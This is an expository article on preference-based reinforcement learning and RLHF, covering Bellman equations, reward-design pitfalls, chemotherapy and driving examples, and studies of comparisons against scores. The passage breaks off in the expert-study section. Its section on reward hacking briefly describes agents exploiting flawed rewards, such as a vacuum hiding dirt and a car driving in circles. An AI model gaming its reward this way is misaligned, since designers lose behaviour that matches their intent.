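# Preference-based reinforcement learning: learning from comparisons when numerical rewards are hard to specify

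## Reinforcement learning with rewards and with preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to make the total reward as large as possible. A designer has to write the rule that produces the rewards. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) doesn't need such a rule, because the agent learns from many comparisons in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. The approach is now best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training large language models. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit it with a decisive part in steering those models toward what people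 want.

### A robot carrying a cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup from a doorway to a table. A *state* is a description of the situation, detailed enough to determine what can happen next. This example has four states: at the door, in the middle of the room, at the table, and spilled. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. At the door and in the middle of the room, it can walk slowly or quickly. Walking slowly always works, but walking quickly spills the cup one time in five, and a spill ends the run. At the table, the robot sets the cup down.

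The designer adds a *reward function* $r(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. For example, a slow stretch might earn −2, a quick stretch −1 because it takes less time, and setting the cup down 10.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. "Always walk slowly" and "always walk quickly" are both policies. A policy can also be random, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run under a policy, such as door, slow, middle, slow, table, set down. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, which in this example is −2 − 2 + 10 = 6.

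The *value* of a policy is the average return when the robot follows that policy from a given state. From the door, the slow policy always has a return of 6, so its value is 6. The quick policy gets the cup to the table in 64% of runs, with a return of 8. The other runs end in a spill and a return of −1 or −2, so its value is 4.6. Most quick runs therefore have a higher return than any slow run, even though the quick policy is worse. The distinction between runs and policies matters because a person who compares behaviour usually sees runs.

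This kind of set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (In the cup example $\gamma$ is 1.) "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

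### The Bellman equation

One could find the best policy by trying each of them many times. The cup problem has only four deterministic policies, but a room with twenty stopping places and two speeds at each already has more than a million. The way out is an observation that Richard Bellman published in 1957 and that van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, take as their starting point: expected sums of rewards have a recursive form. The value of a state equals the expected reward for the next action plus the (discounted) value of wherever that action leads. In symbols,

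$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big],$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big].$$

We can solve the cup problem with the second equation by working backward from the table, which is worth 10. In the middle of the room, walking slowly is worth −2 + 10 = 8 and walking quickly is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7, so walking slowly is better and the middle is worth 8. At the door, walking slowly is worth −2 + 8 = 6 and walking quickly is worth −1 + 0.8 × 8 = 5.4, so walking slowly is better there too.

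This approach is called dynamic programming. A common version, value iteration, repeatedly applies the second equation to every state. With finitely many states and $\gamma$ below 1, it converges to the optimal values, a standard result that *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates.

Dynamic programming also solves credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of a trajectory account for its outcome. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, dynamic programming splits the choice of a whole policy into single-step choices, each of which takes into account the value of what comes after. The value of 8 for the middle of the room already includes the 10 points at the table, so nobody has to decide how much of that reward belongs to the careful walk from the door.

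According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), standard dynamic programming needs an accurate model of how the environment behaves and a known reward function. Reinforcement learning relaxes the need for a model and keeps Bellman's recursion. The robot doesn't need to know in advance that walking quickly spills one cup in five, because it can learn this by walking. But in the usual methods it still receives a numerical reward after each action, which goes into the $r(s,a)$ term of the equation, and PbRL removes this term.

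### Taking the reward away

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formal description, called a Markov decision process with preferences. It has six parts, $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$. The first five are the states, the actions, the distribution over starting states, the transition probabilities (written $p$ above) and the discount factor. The sixth replaces the reward function with $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, the probability that the person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$.

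$\rho$ is a probability because the person can err and might give different answers when shown the same two runs a week apart. The agent usually does not know $\rho$. It has only a finite list of answers, each recording which of two runs the person preferred on one occasion.

Many algorithms simplify further by assuming that every pair has a winner, so that $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = 1 - \rho(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)$. This rules out ties and answers of "I can't say", which is restrictive because people can't always choose. Someone who cares about both speed and a dry carpet, but can't say how much of one is worth giving up for the other, may be unable to rank a fast run that loses a few drops against a slow run that loses none.

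Without a reward, it is less obvious what makes a policy good. Wirth and colleagues say that a policy satisfies a preference if it makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the rejected one. Since preferences can contradict each other, there may be no policy that satisfies them all, and an algorithm has to trade violations off against each other.

Most theoretical work instead assumes that a reward exists but is hidden. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person's satisfaction with a trajectory is the sum of hidden rewards, one per step, and that her probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between the two sums. A formula for this probability is called a choice model. Under these assumptions, "value" and "best policy" mean the same as they do when rewards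 are observed.

Even so, the Bellman equation no longer works as a learning rule. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, point out that comparisons cannot determine the hidden rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves every preference unchanged. If every run in the cup example lasts three steps, with the robot standing still after a spill, adding 5 to every reward raises each return by 15. The difference between any two returns stays the same, and so does every answer the person would give, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether the reward for setting the cup down is 10 or 15.

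This shift is harmless by itself because it doesn't change which policy is best when runs have equal length. The larger loss comes from how little information each answer contains. Novoseller and colleagues note that an answer is often a single bit, concerns only the pair shown, and includes nothing explicit about the actions inside either run. If the person prefers run A, the agent still has to work out whether the reason was the pace at the door or a wobble near the table. Credit assignment, which dynamic programming handled automatically, is an open problem again. One remedy is to fit a reward function, called a *learned reward*, to the comparisons and then use value iteration or a similar method. How well this works depends on how well the learned reward assigns credit.

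### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

A person can also compare units smaller than a whole run. Wirth and colleagues find three kinds of preference in the literature, which differ mainly in how they split the work between the person and the algorithm.

An *action preference* compares two actions in the same state, for instance walking slowly and walking quickly from the middle of the room. This is nearly ideal for the algorithm, because the preferred action in every state makes up a policy. It is harder for the person, who has to predict the rest of the run, including what the robot will do after this step, to give a useful answer. If she judges only by the immediate effect, she will prefer walking quickly (−1 against −2) and mislead the robot. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, accounts for the rest of the run by defining action $a$ as better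 than action $b$ under policy $\pi$ if taking $a$ and then following $\pi$ is better than taking $b$ and then following $\pi$. A simulator can then replace the person's prediction by playing out several runs from each action. The preferred action is the one whose runs win more of the comparisons.

With a *state preference*, the person says which of two states she would rather see the robot in, such as the middle of the room or the door. Formally, this means that some action available in the preferred state is better than every action available in the other. Unlike action preferences, state preferences relate distant parts of the problem to each other. They are also a little easier to give, though the person still has to estimate the future. To turn a ranking of states into a policy, the algorithm must also know which actions lead to the better states. Short-term judgements are a problem here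 too, because it is unclear whether one visit to an excellent state should count for more than several visits to a fairly good one.

To give a *trajectory preference*, a person watches two runs and picks the one she prefers. She doesn't need to predict anything because she sees the outcome, and she can tell a jerky path from a smooth one without knowing anything about robots. Wirth and colleagues judge this the least demanding kind of preference for the person, and they attribute its popularity to the usual aim of sparing her complexity. It is also the most general kind, since the other two can be rewritten as comparisons of very short trajectories. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) still lists it as the most common.

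Comparing two runs is easier for a person than specifying numerical rewards, but it makes credit assignment harder for the algorithm. Credit assignment is harder still when the runs begin in different states, because the person may be reacting to the starting state rather than the behaviour. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs.

Shorter clips ease the problem. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* proposed comparing pairs of short runs from a common starting state. In most of its tests, a run lasted ten steps. Runs on a simulated bicycle lasted 300, but the simulator's time steps were so small that this came to a few seconds of riding. Recent papers often define the problem in terms of segments, as *PB$^2$* (2025) does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward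 Hacking* (2025) still uses whole trajectories because it considers them the more principled choice for simulating human feedback, but it suggests that the harder credit assignment may account for noise in its results. Clips can also mislead the person judging them, since a run looks fine if the clip stops just before a cup tips over.

### Where the approach came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace PbRL to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag came from robotics and wanted to train swarms of small robots without a simulator. In their method, presented in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a robot performs a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the algorithm fits an estimate of the return to the rankings. The robot then uses that estimate to generate the next candidate. Cheng and colleagues started from preference learning,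 the branch of machine learning that predicts rankings, and trained a program to rank the available actions in each state.

Two papers followed in 2012, the work on short clips by Wilson and colleagues and *APRIL* by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012). Akrour and colleagues described the situation in which the approach has most to offer, where the expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the task but can often still rank what the robot does.

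In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the agent copies her, whereas in PbRL the agent produces the behaviour and the person only judges it. Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with demonstrations, but uses them to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. The dueling bandit problem is roughly PbRL with a single state, where the task is to find the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons.

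Wirth and colleagues published a survey of preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) in 2017. In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's comparisons of short clips, in tasks including Atari games. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats their paper as the primary reference for the modern method, although Christiano's group called it preference-based reinforcement learning rather than RLHF. The earliest papers in which Kaufmann and colleagues find the name RLHF date from 2021 and 2022, and several are about language models. Some writers treat the two names as synonyms. Kaufmann and colleagues prefer to use RLHF as the wider term, which also covers numerical scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language, and to keep PbRL for feedback that only indicates which of several things is better.

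## Why reward values are hard to write down

The rewards in the cup example were −2 for a slow stretch, −1 for a quick one and 10 for setting the cup down. The task doesn't determine these numbers, but the best policy depends on them. If the reward for setting the cup down is above 7, the robot should walk slowly all the way. If it is between 5 and 7, the robot should hurry from the door and slow down in the middle of the room. If it is below 5, the robot should hurry throughout, spilling 36% of its cups. A designer who wants few spills has no obvious reason to set this reward to 10 rather than 4.

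Wirth and colleagues warn that small changes in a reward can produce very different behaviour. They list four difficulties in defining rewards: reward hacking, reward shaping, outcomes that seem to need an infinite penalty, and trade-offs between objectives.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward without doing what its designer wanted. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering up the dirt instead of removing it. Similarly, a car that is rewarded for making progress can drive in circles, collecting the same reward repeatedly without arriving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe this loophole as common. They dislike the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the agent is at fault, when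 the agent is correctly maximising a flawed function.

Knox and colleagues also suggest finding such flaws by editing a run as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The test depends on a preference, because someone must already be able to say which version is worse.

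A reward can also be flawed because the designer left something out. If a driving reward counts progress but not passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake hard. A person comparing two rides can catch this by noticing the jolting, even if no one thought of comfort in advance. Comparisons help only with problems the person can see, though, and a reward fitted to her answers can have loopholes of its own.

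### Reward shaping

A reward given only for success may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. If the cup robot had to cross a large building and earned nothing until it reached the table, it might wander for days before its first reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The reward then has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and Wirth and colleagues note that experimenters often struggle to balance the two.

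Suppose the designer gives the cup robot 5 points for reaching the middle of the room, and the robot can also turn back. The robot loses 4 points and gains 5 each time it walks slowly from the middle to the door and back, so the best policy is to keep walking back and forth forever and never deliver the cup.

A known fix for this is to take the 5 points away again whenever the robot leaves the middle, in any direction. The robot then loses 4 points for each lap of pacing, and every finished run has its original return, but the robot still gets an early sign of progress. Ng, Harada and Russell published the general form of this fix in 1999 and proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

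Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that at least 13 used reward shaping. Some shaping terms rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes. These are rules of thumb for driving well, and each is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none separated the shaping terms from the true objective or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy.

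### Infinite penalties and trade-offs

Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient (an example from Wirth and colleagues), seem so bad that no finite reward is low enough. But a reward of minus infinity fails when every policy carries some risk of that outcome. If one treatment kills one patient in a thousand and another kills one in two, the average return is minus infinity for both, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The designer therefore has to pick a finite number, which determines how much risk the agent will accept.

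Knox and colleagues show how to calculate this risk for a driving reward. They consider three trajectories: the car stays parked ($\tau_{idle}$), it arrives safely ($\tau_{succ}$), or it crashes halfway ($\tau_{crash}$). Writing $G$ for the return, they look for the probability $p$ of a safe arrival at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\tau_{idle}) = p\,G(\tau_{succ}) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_{crash}).$$

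If parking is worth 0, arriving 1 and crashing −9, a car that crashes on one trip in ten has the same expected reward as a parked car. With 10 km trips and crashes halfway through on average, that is one collision every 95 km. To raise this break-even point to a million kilometres per collision, the designer would have to make the penalty for a crash about 100,000 times as large as the reward for arriving.

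Nine of the published driving rewards came with enough detail for this calculation. In seven of them, a trip that ends in a crash halfway has a higher return than staying parked. None of the nine demands safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

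A practical argument for mild penalties is that a learner that still drives badly may respond to harsh ones by never moving. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. But someone still has to decide what the true value is.

Trade-offs between less dramatic outcomes are also hard to put into numbers. A driving reward may have to combine into one number progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. Passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians would weight these differently, and the right weights may vary by region. According to Wirth and colleagues, designers who don't know the right trade-off have to try several sets of weights and see which produces the behaviour they expected.

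One can also put off choosing a trade-off between rewards. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy developed a form of value iteration for clinical trial data that works with several reward functions at once and finds all the actions that no other action dominates. However, someone still has to write each reward as a number.

### A simulated cancer treatment

Chemotherapy combines the last two difficulties, because a patient can die and because the drug that shrinks the tumour is also toxic. Zhao and colleagues (2009) built a simple simulation of it to test whether reinforcement learning could find good dosing schedules. Each month $t$ for six months, the agent chooses a dose $D_t$ between 0 and 1. The state consists of the tumour size $M_t$ and the toxicity $W_t$, which change as follows:

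$$W_{t+1}=W_t+0.1\max(M_t,M_0)+1.2\,(D_t-0.5),$$
$$M_{t+1}=M_t+0.15\max(W_t,W_0)-1.2\,(D_t-0.5).$$

The second equation applies only while there is a tumour; once its size reaches 0, the patient is cured for good. The dose appears in both equations with opposite signs, so it adds as much to the toxicity in a given month as it takes off the tumour. The risk of death rises with the sum of tumour size and toxicity and never falls to zero, so the penalty for death cannot be infinite.

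Zhao and colleagues used four thresholds and eight scores to reward the agent each month. The agent gets −60 if the patient dies. Otherwise it gets 5 if toxicity falls by at least 0.5, −5 if toxicity rises by at least 0.5, and 0 in between. It also gets 15 if the tumour disappears, 5 if it shrinks by at least 0.5, −5 if it grows by at least 0.5, and 0 in between.

Zhao and colleagues explain only the two largest scores. Death has a high penalty because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials, and a cure has a relatively high bonus. This explanation doesn't determine the exact scores, −60 for death and 15 for a cure, but their ratio matters. Counting only these two scores, a treatment that will either cure or kill the patient this month is better on average than a month without change if the risk of death is below 20%. If the score for death were −600, the limit would be about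 2.4%.

These reward values nevertheless worked quite well. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients and compared it with ten constant doses, using 200 new patients for each treatment. The learned policy had a better survival rate than any constant dose and the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity, though some constant doses did better on either tumour size or toxicity alone. They said they did not know how other reward values would have changed the treatment.

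Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, who developed preference-based policy iteration, took the same simulation and removed the scores. (They describe Zhao and colleagues as having noticed that the numbers strongly influence the results, which is more than the 2009 paper claims.) They compared two courses of treatment by a rule:

- If the patient survives one course and dies in the other, the course she survives is better.
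- If she dies in both, neither is better.
- If she survives both, a course is better only if it does at least as well on two measures, the highest toxicity during the six months and the tumour size at the end. If each course wins on one measure, neither is better.

No exchange rate between toxicity and tumour size appears anywhere in this rule. The price is that many pairs yield no answer.

The program trained on 1,000 simulated patients with random starting conditions and could choose among four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. To compare two doses in a state, it simulated ten pairs of treatment courses. One course in each pair began with the first dose and the other with the second. The program recorded a preference if one dose led to the preferred course significantly more often. It learned to rank the doses in each state from these preferences, followed that ranking to generate new comparisons,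 and repeated the process up to ten times.

On 200 new patients, the learned policy, unlike the policy that chose doses at random, achieved a combination of toxicity and tumour size that no random mixture of the four constant doses could match. It also had a lower death rate than the constant and random policies, a statistically significant difference.

The experiment shows that an incomplete ordering can be enough to train a sensible policy. It provides little evidence about doctors' preferences, because the rule supplied every preference. It also doesn't show that preferences work better than numerical rewards, because the only reported comparison was with constant and random dosing. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained on arbitrary numerical rewards had also beaten constant doses.

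The rule also has a weakness. It puts survival first when comparing two courses of treatment, but the program then counts wins. Suppose a dose kills one patient in ten and does better on both measures for the other nine, while the alternative kills nobody. The riskier dose wins about nine comparisons out of ten, so the program prefers it. Counting wins removes the need for a number like −60, but it discards the information that one loss was much worse than the others.

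Dosing research has not moved far beyond such simulations. The review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* discusses reinforcement learning for chemotherapy dosing in terms of simulated patients, and describes the approach as less mature in oncology than other machine learning.

### How people choose the numbers

Most designers settle on a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and repeat. The designers of eight of the driving rewards described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had worked this way. In a survey of 24 practitioners reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

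Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants assigned a reward to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

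Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. One person chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole run, because 0.3 per step adds up. Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes to rating how good each condition is by itself, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over a run.

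Asking this participant for preferences between states would not have prevented the mistake, because the participant thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty and would have said so. Comparing whole runs would probably have revealed the mistake, since an agent that spends a run drinking never eats.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants they could assess for this, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that worked much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward led to a total training score of 138,092 with one of these algorithms, compared with 1,031 for the reward they submitted.

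In a larger computer experiment with similar results, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did under each discount factor, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward tuned for weeks may therefore look good only with the settings used to tune it.

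The study covers one artificial task and an hour of each person's time. It is also weaker evidence for replacing rewards than it appears from the 53% figure, because a correct reward was easy to write. Participants could have given 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available algorithms could learn from that. Instead, 97% of them added shaping to try to help the agent, which made the reward hard to write.

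### Where a program can check success

If the true measure of success is easy to write down and the agent can learn from it, there is little reason to ask people for comparisons. Mathematics and programming come closest to meeting these conditions. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and tests can show whether code does its job. The reward can then be 1 for success and 0 for failure. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts instruction following, which often depends on subjective human preferences, with code, where running the program gives an objective signal.

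Even for code generation, a reward of 0 or 1 isn't always the best one to train on. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards based on tests can be slow, sparse and misleading. They compared five reward functions on four language models. A reward from static checking, which inspects code without running it, improved three of the four models and cut training time by up to half for some. Static checking can't establish that a program does what its user wanted, so here an indirect measure was the better one to train on, as in shaping.

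Trade-offs return as soon as the designer wants more than a correct answer. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains language models to answer questions by searching for information within a budget. A program can check the answers, but the reward still has four weighted parts:

$$R_{total} = \alpha R_{acc} + \beta R_{format} + \delta R_{length} + \gamma_q R_{tool}.$$

The parts cover accuracy, correct format, length and economical use of search. One factor in the last part is the share of the budget left after a correct answer, so an agent that answers correctly after spending 80% of its budget gets 0.2 for this factor. The designer must again choose weights to set how much a saved search is worth compared with a correct answer.

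Outside software, someone first has to build a way to check whether a task succeeded. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, survey language models that write programs for robots and other machines, and they argue that trustworthy evidence about what these programs do is becoming the bottleneck. On one benchmark, the best of 13 automatic judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling whether a robot had succeeded at a manipulation task, where guessing would give 0.5. In an analysis of failed runs on another system, about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction did not mention or that contradicted it, so a robot could follow the instruction faithfully and still earn no reward.

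### Rewards written by language models

Another argument for keeping numerical rewards is that people no longer have to write them. A designer can describe the task in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward as code. Eureka, the best-known system of this kind, gives the model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and the model writes several candidate rewards. Eureka trains an agent on each candidate and returns a summary of the training statistics to the model, which writes improved versions.

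According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward, a similar system that also uses human feedback, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

These systems automate trial and error, which still takes a lot of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that methods like Eureka need many full training runs, with thousands of policy updates after each request to the language model. Li and colleagues report that a full run of Eurekaverse, a related system that writes training environments instead of rewards, takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and costs about $15 in language model fees.

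The search may not need to be elaborate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares existing methods on a common benchmark, giving each the same feedback and training budget. A combination of a few simple design choices did significantly better than the earlier methods tested.

The more serious limit is in how such a system chooses the best candidate. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) notes that Eureka's original experiments relied on existing fitness functions, programs that score how well a trained agent does the task. The designer has already specified the goal in the fitness function, so the language model only has to find a reward from which an agent learns quickly. Eureka's success is therefore good evidence that language models can do reward shaping, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what counts as success.

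*Agentic Robot Creation* uses the 2026 model GPT-6 Astra in its own version of Eureka. The model first builds an evaluator for each task, so the method doesn't need a ready-made fitness function, but a mistake in the evaluator can send the whole search in the wrong direction. After training, the model, instead of a person, compares the candidates and decides how to revise the rewards.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods often need either human feedback or extensive search because writing one reward for a whole task is complex. It instead divides the task into short subtasks and uses a simpler reward for each.

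That approach suits a robot that has to grasp a handle and then open a door. It would not determine the reward values in the cancer simulation, because those depend on how much toxicity patients and doctors would accept for a smaller tumour. A language model could easily write code that scores toxicity, tumour size and death, and a search could find a version from which an agent learns fast, but the search would need a measure of that trade-off to rank the resulting treatments.

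## When comparing behaviour is easier than scoring it

A doctor who can't say how many points of toxicity a smaller tumour is worth may still be able to say which of two courses of treatment went better. PbRL relies on people finding such comparisons easier than giving absolute scores, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the wide use of comparisons to this assumption. Experiments with people support the assumption for some tasks and contradict it for others.

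### Why comparing might be easier

Comparing behaviour can be easier than scoring it partly because a comparison needs no shared numerical scale. Suppose two people score runs of the cup robot from 1 to 10. One gives a 7 to any run without a spill, and the other saves 7 for runs that are also quick. The average of their scores then depends on how each person uses the scale as well as on how good the run was, even if both would pick the same run as better. The same problem arises when one person becomes stricter during the afternoon. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-quality study in which people scored images in seven sessions. The researchers then had to run eight more experiments to put the scores on one scale.

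People can also recognise good behaviour that they couldn't describe or perform. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), six people who didn't know the simulator taught a simulated one-legged robot to backflip, a task with no known reward function. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *PrefO2O* that comparing clips is often easier than demonstrating a task, because it doesn't require precise guidance about actions. People may also notice things that an existing reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips, each shown with its return above it. When the clip with the higher return looked clumsy or indirect, most volunteers preferred the other.

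Finally, a person can judge a finished run without working out which step mattered. This advantage shrinks when they see only a short segment, because they may have to guess what happens next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices between segments depended on the segments' start and end states, not only on the rewards collected in between.

Of these reasons, only the lack of a scale favours comparing over scoring. The other two are reasons to ask people for judgements instead of a reward function, and they support ratings equally well, because a person who gives a whole run 7 out of 10 also doesn't have to describe good behaviour, perform it or say which step mattered. For example, people taught the backflip both by rating clips and by comparing them.

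### Chess symbols

Chess experts can convey a lot about a game without numbers. Annotators mark moves with six symbols, from "??" for a blunder through "?", "?!", "!?" and "!" to "!!" for an excellent move. For positions, "=" means that the chances are equal, "+=" that White is better, "±" that White has the upper hand, and "+−" that White has a decisive advantage. Mirrored versions of the last three describe the same advantages for Black.

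These symbols rank positions but don't give the winning probabilities a program needs to weigh risks. Suppose it can choose between a certain "±" and a line of play that leads to "+−" or "=" with equal probability. If White wins 95% of "+−" positions, 75% of "±" positions and 50% of "=" positions (ignoring draws), the certain "±" is better, with a 75% chance of winning against 72.5%. If White wins only 70% of "±" positions, which is also consistent with the symbols, the gamble is better.

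Move and position symbols also differ in how they assign credit. A position symbol usually reflects the whole sequence of moves that led there, much like a judgement on a trajectory, and doesn't show which of those moves were good. A move symbol singles out one move but doesn't describe the position. For example, "!!" can mark the only move that avoids immediate defeat, even though the player may still be losing afterwards.

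Chess annotation symbols are ratings on an ordered scale. An annotator can look at one position at a time, and the comparisons follow from the labels. Any "±" position is better for White than any "+=" position, but two "±" positions remain unranked, as does any position marked "∞", which means the evaluation is unclear. A rating scale can therefore work without numbers, but this isn't evidence that people judge better when they look at two things together. Two annotators may also draw the line between "±" and "+=" in different places.

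### Experiments with online workers

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested the difference directly. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted how many were the wrong way round, with a tie counting as half an error. The results below are from the fuller version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Times are medians for the whole task.

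| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photo | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
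| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. These two tasks are the most like judging behaviour, and comparing had the lower error in one while scoring had it in the other. Comparing had the lower error in the remaining five tasks, but by a wide margin only for circles and piano notes.

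The result is still surprising, because anyone can turn scores into comparisons by ordering them, so scores would seem to contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues reply that this would follow only if people compared two things by scoring each and subtracting, and the lower error rates suggest that they don't. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed the data and found the strongest evidence of a difference between direct and converted comparisons for ages, search results and taglines, the tasks it classes as more subjective. A difference doesn't show which kind of answer is more accurate.

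The times are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison version presented the questions in pairs, so workers may have given fewer answers. If each question appeared in only one pair, they gave half as many, which would mean that a single comparison took about as long as a single score in most tasks.

Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time, for the three tasks where this was possible. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three, and halved the squared error in the estimated distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, scores gave slightly better estimates (0.350 against 0.358).

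A theorem in the same work helps explain this pattern. It assumes that each answer reflects the true value, or the true difference between two values, plus random error. With enough data, spread evenly over the items or pairs, the error of the best estimate then shrinks at the same rate for scores and comparisons. The better method therefore depends on how noisy the answers are, and collecting more answers doesn't change which one it is. The theorem doesn't give a usable noise threshold for choosing between them, because the constants in its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

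### Experiments with experts

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had specialists in Chinese painting both score and compare the same works. The 150 paintings fell into three categories, with five experts for each. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in each category on the same aspects.

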